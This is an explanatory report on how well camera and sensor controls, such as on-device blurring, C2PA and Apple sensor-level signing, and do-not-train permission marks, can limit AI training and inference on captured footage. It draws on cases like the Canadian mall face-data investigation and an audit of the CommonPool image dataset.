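# Can Camera and Sensor Controls Limit What AI Does with Captured Data?

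## How captured data reaches a machine, and where a device can intervene

A capture device is any device that records the world, such as a camera, phone, microphone or pair of smart glasses. For most of their history, these devices output whatever they recorded, and law, contracts and social norms governed how people used it. Manufacturers and researchers now build controls into the devices. Some cameras sign each photograph so that other people can check where it came from, and some discard detail before any data leaves the camera. Some chips can prove to a remote computer which software they are running, a process called attestation.

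A control of this kind can work as designed and still do little to limit downstream use, meaning anything people or machines do with data after it leaves the capture device. Most of the concern is about two downstream uses, training an AI model on a recording and running a trained model on it.

### A camera over a doorway

Suppose a shop owner mounts a camera above the door to count visitors. The task needs perhaps one number an hour, but the camera records faces, clothes, gait and who arrives with whom. With different software, someone could use the same footage to recognise the visitors' faces, infer their behaviour (who lingers, who comes every Tuesday, who seems drunk), or train an image generator, a model that learns from existing pictures to produce new ones.

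A version of this doorway camera ran in twelve Canadian shopping malls in the summer of 2018. Cadillac Fairview, a large property company, had put cameras in its touch-screen mall directories, which it said were for monitoring foot traffic and estimating visitors' age and gender. It told regulators that all processing happened on the spot and that the system kept only anonymous results. Investigators then copied the database of its contractor, Mappedin. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020) reports that they found 5,061,324 numerical representations of faces.

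The software did overwrite each photograph within milliseconds, as the company had promised. But it first converted the face into a list of measurements, which it sent to Mappedin's server with the time and the camera's identity. Mappedin could not explain why, because the programmer responsible had left. Cadillac Fairview said it had not known that the database existed, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Cadillac Fairview Collected 5 Million Shoppers’ Images* (2020). The investigators found no sign that anyone had used the measurements to identify shoppers, but the measurements were suitable for face recognition and could have been used that way if someone had tried.

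### From the scene to the model

When a woman walks into a shop, light from her face reaches the camera's lens before any data exists. At this stage, the camera's designer and whoever chose where to point it can limit what it captures, and the woman can wear a hat to hide part of her face.

*Pre-capture Privacy via Adaptive Single-Pixel Imaging* (2024) distinguishes post-capture privacy, where software removes personal detail from an existing picture, from pre-capture privacy, where the detail is never recorded. The paper's prototype views the scene through a pattern of openings and adapts the pattern so that the optics leave out the fine detail of whatever the system should keep anonymous.

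The sensor then converts the light into numbers, one reading for each of perhaps several million points. These raw readings are held briefly in the camera's memory, where only the chip maker and the developer of the firmware (the camera's built-in software) can intervene. The simplest measure at this stage is a lower-resolution sensor. *Privacy-preserving Optics for Enhancing Protection in Face De-identification* (2024) reviews low-resolution cameras and lenses that blur on purpose, and cautions that attackers may be able to reverse-engineer the blur if it is the only protection.

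Next, a circuit called the image signal processor turns the raw readings into a picture with believable colours, using settings that the manufacturer chose. *CamPro* (2024) adjusts two of the processor's steps, colour correction and the brightness curve, on an ordinary camera module. The aim is to make face recognition software fail on the resulting pictures while software that recognises human activities keeps working.

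The camera then compresses the picture and saves it as a file, with metadata such as the time and the camera's model. If the file is on a memory card, the shop owner holds it. Saving the file is the last stage at which the device can act, by signing, labelling or encrypting it. Anything the manufacturer wants the camera to contribute later has to be in the file when it leaves the camera.

The file usually goes to an app, which may come from a company that had no part in making the camera. *Ring's Little-Known AI Apps Let Landlords Monitor Tenants* (Puri, 2026) describes third-party AI apps for Ring home cameras that count guests, track workers, and watch pets and wildlife. An owner can therefore give a camera a new purpose years after buying it, without changing the hardware.

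The platform, the online service behind the app, stores the footage, and its operator holds the data whatever the customer believes about ownership. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, examined the February 2026 contract of Flock, a company whose licence-plate cameras watch roads in thousands of US communities. The contract gives the customer formal ownership of the data but gives Flock the exclusive right to decide when, how and in what format the customer can see it.

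Chamberlain, an American maker of garage-door openers, uses AI to caption clips from the cameras it sells under the name myQ. One sample caption in Chamberlain's *Video AI Processing* reads "A man pushed a garbage can out of the garage". The feature turns on automatically for eligible cameras when the owner takes out a video subscription. GeekRadar's *myQ's new terms widen what Chamberlain can do with camera footage* (2026) explains that permission to train models on the clips is a separate setting in a separate menu. Chamberlain says that customers volunteer data for improving its AI and can opt out at any time. However, opting out does not end the company's licence to footage it obtained earlier.

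Captured footage can then be copied into other software. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has promised that "We will not add facial recognition to our devices". *Surveillance Company Tells Cops It Wants to Add Facial Recognition* (Koebler, 2026) reports that another company, VIDIZMO, has been telling police it can supply the missing feature. VIDIZMO says a police agency would export clips under the agency's own authorised access and import them into VIDIZMO's software. VIDIZMO's chief executive admitted that the company had not yet built the export tool or run face recognition on Flock footage, so this is only an offer. However, the offer does not depend on Flock's agreement, and VIDIZMO had not informed Flock.

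The copy can then be used for training or inference. In training, a developer uses the recording as one of many examples to adjust a model's internal numbers, and can then delete the file while keeping what the model learned from it. People often handle the footage as well. Cox (2025), in *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI*, found that Flock had workers in the Philippines reviewing and classifying footage. In inference, a finished model takes the recording as input and produces a conclusion, such as a head count or a name, without being changed by it. Cutting off access to a recording therefore prevents further inference from it, but does not erase earlier conclusions or affect a model already trained on it.

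### Hashes, signatures, certificates and keys

Several device controls rest on a few ideas from cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash or digest. The same file always yields the same digest, and a tiny change yields a very different one. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Comparing digests is a quick way to check whether two files are identical, but it doesn't show whether a change was fraudulent. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* points out that a newspaper's routine crop changes the digest, just as a forgery does.

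A digital signature ties a digest to a signer, who has two matching keys. The signer makes signatures with a secret private key, and anyone can check them with the public key. RSA is one of the methods in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's standard. In a toy version, suppose the doorway camera's private key is 7, its public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the 9:14 frame's digest is 4. The camera raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. A checker raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, then divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the frame's digest. If someone had retouched the frame, its digest would no longer be 4 and the check would fail. Real keys run to hundreds of digits, because anyone could work out the 7 from a public key this small.

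A certificate is a short document that names a public key and its holder, signed by an issuer whom the checker already trusts. For example, the camera's manufacturer might certify that the key (3, 33) belongs to the unit with serial number 0417. If a thief later gets that unit's private key, the manufacturer can revoke the certificate, which means announcing that nobody should trust it any more.

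All of this depends on the keys staying secret, so camera makers put them in a secure enclave, a separate, hardened part of a chip that uses a key without revealing it. Encryption also uses secret keys. It scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it, whereas anyone can read a signed photograph. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a signature assures a recipient that the claimed signer signed the data and that nobody has modified it since, and neither assurance limits what the recipient may do with the picture.

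### What a control does to the person who receives the recording

Device controls with similar internal mechanisms can affect the recipient quite differently, so it helps to sort them by effect. A control can inform the recipient, remove information, mislead the recipient's model, or withhold readable data.

Signatures and permission marks only provide information. A permission mark is a machine-readable statement, in a file or beside it, of whether AI may train on the file or analyse it. The main industry standard for signed provenance (a file's origin and editing history) is C2PA, and the public knows its records as Content Credentials. *Content Credentials* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, describes these records as claims by an identifiable signer, which do not by themselves establish that a picture is true. It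 adds that creators can now attach a "do not train" tag. A developer who receives the doorway footage with such a tag still receives the complete footage, so the tag limits its use only if the developer chooses to comply or is legally obliged to.

On-device transforms remove information in the optics, sensor or processor before anyone else receives the data. In the extreme case, a doorway camera outputs only a count of visitors, such as 41 at ten o'clock. No model can recover a face from that number, but the owner also cannot go back to the footage after a burglary. Milder transforms keep more information and so leave more to exploit. A camera along the lines of *CamPro* would frustrate face recognition but, by design, still support inferences about what people are doing, which visitors might also object to. The directories in the Canadian malls illustrate a similar risk, since they deleted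 the pictures but sent the measurements on.

Protective perturbations are small changes to an image, hardly visible to people, that aim to make AI models misread it. The protection lasts only as long as the recipient's model keeps misreading the image.

A camera can encrypt footage as it is captured and have the key released only to software that passes attestation, so that a counting program could open the file but a face recogniser could not. Footage protected this way is called sealed data. Sealing does not control what happens to the footage after the approved software opens it.

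*Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing* (Lian, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) shows by an information-theoretic argument that fixed optics cannot blur everyone's face and still let only an authorised program, such as one used by the police, restore it. If the recording keeps enough information for that program to restore the face, any other observer of the recording has the same information. The paper instead proposes changing the state of the optics for every frame and treating that state as something like a key, without which the recording reveals little. A designer who wants to recover faces later therefore has to keep those states secret.

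### What "reliably restrict" means

"This camera prevents AI misuse" is a claim without content until the person making it has answered four questions.

A transform that defeats face recognition may not affect behaviour analysis, and training an image generator might not need recognisable faces.

How well a control protects footage depends on who it is meant to stop. The doorway camera's footage may pass to the shop owner, the platform, an employee with a grudge, a burglar, the police or a well-funded AI company. Flock's promise binds Flock but doesn't restrict an agency that exports its own clips.

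Controls tend to cover normal operation and miss some recordings. In the malls, software overwrote the photographs during ordinary operation, but Mappedin also kept sixteen one-hour videos from a calibration exercise, three of them with sound. Provenance records are generally optional, as the NSA and its partners note, and a feature added to next year's cameras does not affect cameras already installed. How much these gaps matter depends on how the data is used. One missed frame may be enough to identify a shopper. A developer training an image generator has little interest in any particular shopper's frame, and could do without most of the shop's footage if enough came from elsewhere.

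How long a control lasts matters because faces change slowly, while contracts can change quickly. Stanley counted at least four changes to Flock's standard terms in seven months, including the removal of a flat promise not to sell customer data. Chamberlain's new terms, which take effect in January 2027, claim a licence that is "perpetual, irrevocable, freely sublicensable, and freely transferable", as Faisal quotes them in *Chamberlain's New MyQ Terms Claim a Permanent Licence to Your Video* (2026). A control that works for two years protects data from such a licence for only those two years.

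A device control reliably restricts a use if it prevents a stated class of recipients from using the device's recordings in that way, for nearly all the recordings and for as long as they could matter to the people in them. A control can fall well short of this demanding standard and still be worth having.

Some controls do not block the use of captured data. A platform can log each search of the doorway footage without preventing any, a permission mark or contract can discourage a use, and a signature can help prove one afterwards. NIST notes that a recipient can show a signature to a third party as evidence of who signed, and the NSA and its partners say that Content Credentials can help creators detect unauthorised training on their work. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) reports a proposal by a professor at Gunma University in Japan for spot audits of AI surveillance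 cameras, though it is unclear whether residents would accept them. An audit in March can establish that someone matched the woman's face in January, but it cannot undo the match. Whether it deters another match depends on the penalty and on who can impose it.

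## What a camera's signature proves

Several companies now sell cameras that sign their photographs. Leica builds signing into several models, and Sony, which had offered it only to news organisations, opened it to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, according to Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. Rechsteiner's *Apple Reference Image* (2026) notes that Google has added signing to the Pixel 10 phones. All three companies use C2PA. Apple instead built its own system, Apple Reference Image, which it announced in September 2026.

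These companies designed signing to help people tell real photographs from fabricated ones. Whether it also affects how the photographs are used later depends on what people or software can conclude from a valid signature.

### Following one photograph through C2PA

Suppose the maker of the doorway camera has added C2PA signing. At 9:14 the camera takes a frame and computes its hash. It then writes several short statements, which C2PA calls assertions. One gives the picture's hash, and others might give the time, camera model, exposure settings, location or photographer's name. The camera hashes every assertion and lists the hashes in a document called the claim. The camera's secure enclave signs the claim, and the camera saves the assertions, the claim, the signature and its certificate with the image.

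The claim ties the statements to the picture and to each other. In the toy example from earlier, the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. Suppose the claim's digest is 9. The camera raises 9 to the 7th power, which gives 4,782,969, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 15, as the signature. Suppose the shop owner then wants the record to show 10:14 instead of 9:14. Changing the time does not affect the picture's hash, but the time assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. If the owner corrects the claim as well, its digest changes to, say, 10. A checker who raises 15 to the 3rd power and divides by 33 still gets a remainder of 9, not 10, so the check fails.

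A viewer's software recomputes the hashes, checks the signature with the public key in the certificate, and then looks up who issued the certificate. Anyone can generate a pair of keys and sign a picture with them, and the signature will pass the check. C2PA (2025), the coalition that maintains the standard, therefore treats "valid" and "trusted" as separate results. A picture is valid if the provenance information verifiably belongs to it. The credential is trusted if its signer is associated with a known trust list, which is a list of accepted certificate issuers.

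If a picture editor then crops the frame, editing software that supports C2PA adds its own signed claim, which refers back to the original. The viewer now relies on the software company as well as the camera maker. Low Entropy's anonymous *C2PA is just a stalking horse for DRM* (2023) objects to this. It argues that a camera's signature means something only if the camera's owner cannot get at the key, because an owner with the key could sign anything, and that the same goes for editing software on a person's own computer. It compares this to digital rights management (DRM), technology that stops people from reaching data on machines they own. It concedes that few people will mind being unable to modify a signing camera, and directs most of its criticism at the editing software.

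If the 9:14 frame passes every check, the viewer knows which camera's key signed the record and that the picture and the statements are unchanged, but not whether the camera's clock was right or whether the visitors were customers or actors. A newspaper could print the frame over a false caption, and the signature would still be valid. C2PA describes its credentials as "not a cure-all for misinformation" and as a complement to fact-checking and the forensic detection of fakes.

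The viewer also has to assume that the data reaching the signing chip came from the lens. Apple built its alternative largely around that assumption.

### Apple's digital negative

In its launch announcement, Apple (2026) promised "an unalterable reference photo, visually confirming what the sensor saw". In its design paper, published on 15 September, Apple (2026) explains why it did not simply adopt C2PA. A modern phone processes the sensor's data heavily before producing the finished picture, and Apple says that existing systems sign only at the end. An attacker could feed false pixel data into the connection from the sensor, or take over the phone's operating system and change the picture, and the phone would sign the result. Apple adds that a viewer could not detect this.

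Signing the sensor's raw readings avoids that problem but creates another, because the readings still need processing. One such step is demosaicing, which fills in the full colour at each point, since each point on the sensor records only one colour. If anyone could do this processing however they liked, the signature would prove little about the final picture. Apple therefore has the phone make a signed "digital negative", which Apple's servers later develop into a viewable picture.

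The photographer has to choose Reference mode, which works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. The sensor restarts in a state where its own firmware cannot alter the pixel data, and it signs the readings before the operating system receives them. Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation WITNESS, whom Apple briefed before the launch, explains in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026) that each sensor generates its own keys on the factory line and never releases the private key. Apple certifies the public key.

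A few values, such as the focal length and the limits of the digital zoom, come from outside the sensor, and the phone's secure enclave signs them. A factory record links the sensor's key to the enclave's key, so Apple can later check that both parts belong to the same phone.

Apple dates photographs with signed time tokens from its timestamp service instead of the phone's clock. The phone fetches a token every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. The sensor signs that token together with the pixels, so the photograph cannot be older than the token. After the capture, the phone requests another token, which sets the latest possible capture time. If the phone fetched a token at 14:00, took the picture at 14:09 and received the next token at 14:10, the record shows that the capture happened within those ten minutes.

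If a photographer loses the network on Monday morning and gets it back on Wednesday evening, the record places a photo taken in between within a window of two and a half days. That window is accurate but too wide to settle a dispute about what happened on Tuesday afternoon. Rechsteiner reports that if Apple cannot verify the earlier token, it uses 31 March 2026 as the start of the window, because the feature did not exist before then.

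The negative can stay on the phone indefinitely, next to an ordinary photograph that the owner can edit. If the owner decides to develop it, the phone uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, a service that Apple designed so that its own staff cannot see the data. The servers check the signatures and the pairing of sensor and enclave. A neural network also computes a confidence score for whether the data has the physical characteristics of real sensor readings. Then the servers demosaic the image, adjust its tones and compress it.

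According to passages quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026), outside experts can examine the software that does this processing. The exception is the confidence model, whose workings Apple keeps private. Gregory finds this defensible because publishing them would help people trying to fool the model.

Apple's signing service then signs the finished picture. The photographer's name and the phone's own key do not appear, and every reference image carries the same Apple signature. The signature combines two methods, including ML-DSA-87, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers.

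Apple can also revoke its endorsement of a single photograph or of every photograph from one sensor. Gregory describes how Apple could revoke all the pictures from one camera if they drift too far from what its sensors should physically produce. According to passages quoted in *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026), Apple keeps a private record of which sensor took which photograph, without the images themselves. Each viewer's device checks the photograph against a list stored on that device, so nobody learns which pictures a person is looking at. A reference image that verifies today can therefore fail next year even if nobody has changed the file.

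### How much better is it?

Apple is right that the place of signing matters. Others who work on provenance also worry about device security. Young (2026), reporting on a Microsoft study, outlines ways to strengthen devices with secure enclaves so that people can authenticate provenance with high confidence. Nikon suspended its C2PA service in 2025 after a security flaw and has not yet restored it.

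But much of Apple's complaint is about how companies have implemented C2PA, and a manufacturer could sign at the sensor and still use the standard's format. Dave Sanford, a reader of Schneier's blog, made this point with the caveat "Unless I missed something". I think he is right about the format, since Apple's servers could presumably have issued a C2PA record under Apple's own certificate. An open standard would have let other companies' software read the results. For now, people can view a reference image only on a device running Apple's 2026 operating systems, although Apple has promised Gregory that outside viewers will follow.

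Apple's remark that a viewer cannot detect a compromise also applies, for a time, to Apple's own system. If someone made a genuine sensor sign false data, the resulting pictures would verify like any others until Apple noticed and revoked them. Apple's system is still an improvement, because an attacker has to defeat the sensor hardware and Apple can revoke the false pictures afterwards.

Critics have focused on how much now depends on Apple. One of Schneier's readers described the design as Apple vouching for the image in place of the photographer. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports a similar complaint from developers on Hacker News and Reddit, who pointed out that the promised anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Another of Schneier's readers feared that someone could compromise a journalist's phone so that Apple would revoke all the journalist's evidence.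 That scenario is speculative, but revoking a sensor does withdraw its genuine photographs along with the forged ones.

Regulation also limits where people can use the system. The system was not available in China at launch, and people in the EU could develop and view reference images but not capture them with an iPhone 18 Pro, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026).

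### Pointing a signing camera at a screen

Suppose someone displays an AI-generated picture on a good monitor and photographs it with a signing camera. The signed record is accurate, because the sensor did capture that light at that time and nobody altered the file afterwards. But the signature doesn't prove that the event in the picture happened.

Apple's design does not obviously prevent someone from passing off a photograph of a screen as a photograph of a real scene. Its paper requires that a reference image "faithfully show what the sensor captured", and a photograph of a monitor meets that requirement. The confidence score tests whether the data looks like the output of a real Apple sensor, which it is. Gregory notes that Apple's paper leaves open whether the fraud analysis also looks for photographs of screens, as specialist capture apps have done for some time.

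According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, its cameras record information at the moment of capture that can show whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen. The photographer uploads the picture to a service called Camera Verify, which issues a web report with a link to share. The report shows that a compatible Sony camera took the picture, and gives the date and time, a summary of edits and the issuer's name. The system uses C2PA and works on ten camera models. Individuals can sign only still photographs, at $24.99 a year, and video verification is still limited to news organisations.

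The depth check blocks the simplest version of the trick, but Stout reports that it gives no result in some conditions. It must also have trouble with genuine photographs of flat things, such as a document, a mural or a poster at a protest. Photographers can leave any item out of a report unless it is compulsory. If the depth result is optional, a reader who does not see it cannot tell whether the check failed, gave no answer or was left out on purpose.

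Even a clear result rules out only a flat surface, so a robbery staged by two actors would still pass. Sony says that its service does not verify "whether what the photo is claimed to show is true", and Stout adds that people can still fake photos, but "it all has to be done in-camera".

### Genuine photographs without a signature

Most genuine photographs have no signature, because the camera was too old, the owner never turned the feature on, or a website removed the record on upload. Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, warn that a C2PA-based system can trust a picture less when the picture has no C2PA data. The anonymous author at Low Entropy expects the opposite problem, that people spreading fakes can leave out credentials and nobody will notice, because pictures without them are normal.

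A missing signature is stronger evidence that a picture is fake when more genuine pictures are signed. Suppose there are 1,000 pictures of a demonstration, 900 genuine and 100 fake, and no fake has a valid signature. If 2 per cent of the genuine pictures are signed, 882 genuine pictures and 100 fakes are unsigned. About 10 per cent of the unsigned pictures are fake, almost the same share as in the full set, so a missing signature is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. If 90 per cent of the genuine pictures are signed, 90 genuine pictures and 100 fakes are unsigned. More than half of the unsigned pictures are then fake, and a viewer would have good reason to be suspicious.

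The people who took those 90 pictures would then be worse off because everyone else signs theirs. They would include people with old or cheap phones and people who turned signing off because they were afraid.

### What the photographer gives away

C2PA records can contain the precise location of a photograph and details about whoever made it. Kaye and Dixon point out that C2PA acknowledges, in its own documentation on potential harms, that the system could cause people to lose control over their personal information and could help others suppress speech. In response, C2PA asks that products let creators opt in, and its standard allows some sensitive metadata to be redacted. Kaye and Dixon reply that a company building a product can override these protections in practice.

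Some of this disagreement comes from photographers wanting different things. A reader of Schneier's blog contrasted a whistleblower, who needs to show that a picture is unedited without being linked to it, with a copyright holder, who needs to show that the picture came from their own camera. Sony's report, which names its issuer and can go into a portfolio, suits the copyright holder. Apple designed its system for the whistleblower. It does not need location data, it hides the phone's internet address from the timestamp service, and outsiders should not be able to tell whether two reference images came from the same phone. Gregory, who worked on C2PA's analysis of harms, credits Apple with separating trust in an image from the identity of its maker.

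Outside observers cannot verify that several images came from one iPhone. Schneier wrote in his summary that the system allows this, but a reader, Chris Boyle, objected that according to Apple's paper it does not. Apple's private revocation record, however, does link photographs to sensors, so anyone who obtained it, by court order or by breaking in, could in principle group pictures by phone. Photographers also lose the protection if they share a negative before developing it. According to Apple's support page, as another reader quoted it, that file may include the phone's serial number and the full frame, even if the photographer had zoomed in.

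### The people in the picture

All these protections are for the person holding the camera. A face recogniser can read the pixels of the signed 9:14 frame without checking the signature, so it will find the woman in the doorway as easily as in an unsigned frame. The same is true of an Apple reference image, which is an ordinary viewable picture once Apple has developed it. Signing does not prevent any class of recipients from making any use of a recording, so by the standard set out earlier it does not restrict downstream use.

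A signature can even make a face match more damaging. An unsigned frame suggests that the woman was in the shop, but she can answer that the file's date is wrong or that somebody faked the picture. With a signed reference image, whoever matched her face can also show that a real sensor captured the picture between 14:00 and 14:10.

Signing can also make it harder to hide people. If a photographer blurs a bystander's face in the ordinary photograph, the face is still visible in the reference image, which Apple designed to preserve whatever the photographer later removed. The photographer can decline to share the reference image, but then has no proof to offer. Sony lets photographers issue a report on an edited picture without revealing the original. Cryptographers have also built a prototype that attaches a mathematical proof to a cropped photograph. The proof lets anyone check that the crop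 came from a signed original through permitted changes, without revealing anything about the part that was cropped out.

Signatures might also make photographs more useful to AI developers. Developers who train image generators have reason to avoid generated pictures, since models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models tend to get worse. A trusted camera signature would let them pick out real photographs automatically and cheaply. The accompanying metadata could provide ready-made labels for time, place and camera settings. Kaye and Dixon, writing about privacy, observe that C2PA data is meant to be easy for any supporting system to ingest and analyse.

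This argument rests on incentives, and its importance depends on how many pictures are signed. Suppose a developer collects 100 million pictures from the web, 60 million of them genuine, and one in a thousand of the genuine ones is signed. That gives 60,000 signed photographs, far too few to train a large image generator. Developers also have plenty of pictures from before image generators became common, which need no signature. The 60,000 could still be used as known real examples to train a filter that sorts the other 99.9 million, so signed photographs might help a developer use unsigned ones. If signing became common enough for viewers to rely on it, developers could rely on it too, even for a photograph whose record also contains a do-not-train statement.

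## Marks that say whether AI may use a file

A do-not-train statement is one kind of permission mark. The main permission mark for signed photographs comes from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which writes extensions to C2PA. The mark is another assertion in the signed record, which protects it from alteration just as it protects the recorded time.

### Four uses and three answers

The Creator Assertions Working Group's draft *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024) defines four uses of a file: data mining, AI inference, generative training and AI training. Data mining means extracting text or data from a file to find patterns, trends and correlations, which includes reading the words on a photographed sign. Generative training is for models that can produce new images, text or sound, while AI training covers other models, such as those that classify pictures or detect objects.

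For each use, the signer can enter "allowed", "not allowed" or "constrained". "Constrained" means that permission depends on conditions. The signer can describe these in a text field or link to a licence. Software may not understand the conditions, so readers must treat "constrained" as "not allowed" unless they have more information.

The shop owner with the doorway camera might refuse both kinds of training but allow inference, because the counting software needs it. Face recognition is also inference, so the same entry allows it. The four standard uses do not separate the two. A signer can add a custom entry, such as one that refuses face recognition, but other companies' software would have to know what it means. The mark expresses only the signer's wishes, so the woman in the doorway has no entry.

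### A wish is different from a record or a barrier

Earlier versions of C2PA included this assertion. Rosenthol (2024), an Adobe employee, wrote on a public mailing list in March 2024 that it had moved to a group concerned with identity, authorship and ownership, with no technical change. An EU consultation referred to "C2PA TDM Assertions" (text and data mining). C2PA (2026) replied in January 2026 that its specification contains no such standard assertion and that the subject is out of scope, though third parties can extend the format.

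It makes sense to keep permission marks separate from provenance records. A provenance record describes what happened to a file, while a permission mark describes what somebody wants, and its legal weight depends on whether that person has the right to demand it. The signature doesn't show who owns the picture. Bitkom's *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, raises this objection and adds that the problem is worse for composite works. For example, a magazine could sign a page as "allowed" when the page includes an agency's photograph that the magazine has no right to offer.

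Keller (2026), in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, separates the vocabulary that defines the uses, the mechanism that attaches a preference to a file or website, and enforcement, which depends on the law. CAWG supplies the vocabulary and the mechanism.

A camera could write the mark at the moment of capture, since it already writes other assertions, but it is unclear whether any camera now on sale does so. One difficulty is that a camera can record the time automatically but not who will own the copyright, which may belong to the photographer, an employer or an agency. If a manufacturer set every unit to "not allowed", an AI developer could also argue that the manufacturer had refused, not the copyright owner. A menu setting chosen by the photographer would mostly avoid that argument.

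### How many publishers use it

IPTC, the news media's technical standards body, surveys publishers' websites through a project called MetaWatch. According to IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion*, images on 1 of 502 publishers' sites carried the CAWG mark. That site was IPTC's own, with four marked images. Bitkom put total use at fewer than 50 signed images.

Publishers are much more likely to use robots.txt, a text file that lists the parts of a website that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, should leave alone. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* shows that 194 publishers' sites (38.1 per cent) tell OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, to stay out. The page gives the total as 504 publishers, although one of its tables adds up to 509. About half the sites (259) block none of the 63 AI crawlers that IPTC tracks, while 123 block more than twenty.

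Many publishers therefore object to AI crawlers, but their objections cover a whole site at once. MetaWatch checks images as websites serve them, so it cannot count marks that photographers added and publishers' software later removed. Crawlers receive the same served versions, so IPTC's count is the relevant one for an AI developer.

### What an audit of 12.8 billion pairs found

So few marks are in use that nobody can yet measure whether developers respect them. The nearest evidence concerns older ways of objecting. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) audited CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image and caption pairs that the DataComp research project released for training AI models. CommonPool contains the images' web addresses instead of the images themselves, so each user downloads the pictures afresh. People had downloaded it more than two million times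 by July 2025.

The researchers could not store the whole collection, so they used two samples of 12.8 million and 128 million image-caption pairs. They kept the pairs with English captions whose images were still accessible, which left 4.8 million and 47.7 million.

They then searched for copyright notices in the captions, in any text visible in the pictures, and in the copyright field of the metadata. In the larger sample, 1.22 million images, or about 2.6 per cent, had a notice in at least one of these places. Scaling this up a hundredfold gives their estimate of 122 million in the full collection. Most of the notices were in the metadata, and few images turned up in more than one of the three searches. A developer who checked only the captions would have found 98,555 of the 1.22 million.

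The researchers checked 955 random images from the collection by hand and found watermarks on 106. From this they estimate that 9 to 13 per cent of the collection is watermarked. One watermark detector scored 97 out of 100 on a standard test but 47 on these images, by a measure that combines missed and false detections. Even a developer who wanted to exclude watermarked images would therefore have trouble doing so automatically.

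They also read the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images. Domains whose terms prohibit scraping (bulk automatic copying) supplied about 60 per cent of the images from this group. The 50 domains supplied roughly 45 per cent of the whole sample, so the known prohibitions cover a little over a quarter of it. Many of the domains belong to storage and delivery companies, so their terms are weak evidence of what the owners of the sites displaying the images wanted.

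The audit shows that large numbers of images with readable ownership claims entered a popular collection, so nobody had reliably filtered them out. It did not check for CAWG marks or establish which images any company trained on. A copyright notice is also a claim of ownership, which is different from a refusal of AI training.

A mark that an owner adds late may not affect a dataset that already lists the file. Common Crawl, the web archive that CommonPool's image addresses came from, follows robots.txt, but sites supplying about 314,000 images in the smaller sample now bar its crawler entirely. Lee and colleagues suspect the owners added the ban after Common Crawl had archived their pages. CommonPool still lists addresses on those sites for its users to download from.

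### What AI developers promise

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, contains the promises that cover the most developers. Companies that sign it commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt. They also commit to telling copyright owners which crawlers they use and which robots.txt features those crawlers support, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

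Marks inside a file have a weaker position. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), signatories will comply with other machine-readable protocols if standards organisations adopt them or an EU-level process identifies them. CAWG's mark would have to meet one of these conditions.

Copyright owners doubt that companies keep even the simpler promise. IPTC's *Generative AI Opt-Out Best Practice Recommendations* (2025) reports that many publishers say some AI crawlers ignore robots.txt, and it recommends firewalls to publishers who want certainty. *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission from Creative Commons, the organisation behind the Creative Commons open licences, also complains that existing tools are not respected. Both complaints come from interested parties, and neither document includes figures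 on how often this happens or names the companies responsible.

Developers also disagree with publishers about what a mark should cover. Keller, who edits a proposed vocabulary at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, says talks there stalled in 2025. Publishers wanted a category for inference, mainly to stop AI summaries from replacing their articles. AI developers opposed it, and public-interest groups worried that owners would gain control over uses that copyright has never covered. By the end of the year, the draft had two categories, one for training large general-purpose models and one for traditional search.

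### When European law gives a mark force

EU law can make a permission mark binding. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. For online works, the reservation can be machine-readable. Developers then need the owner's permission to mine the work. The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and obeying such reservations, and the Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026.

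The law does not specify which marks count. The Commission is trying to draw up an agreed list, which it would review at least every two years. *Copyright & AI* (2026), a Disruptive Competition Project article that argues the technology industry's case, reports that a first workshop in June 2026 ended in disagreement and that the Commission delayed the second. It also reports that the Commission is giving particular attention to CAWG's mark and to TDMRep, a format that publishers mostly apply to whole websites. Creative Commons still said in October that the field had no agreed standard.

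In Germany, a photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that builds image datasets, for copying a picture from an agency's website whose written terms forbade automated use. The Hamburg courts rejected the claim. The appeal court held in December 2025 that the agency's plain-language terms were not a reservation that software could act on when LAION made the copy in 2021. González Otero, in *AI and copyright*, describes the resulting question as how to get from "machine-readable" to "machine-actionable" reservations. Software can act on CAWG's fixed labels more easily than on legal prose, provided that crawlers look for them.

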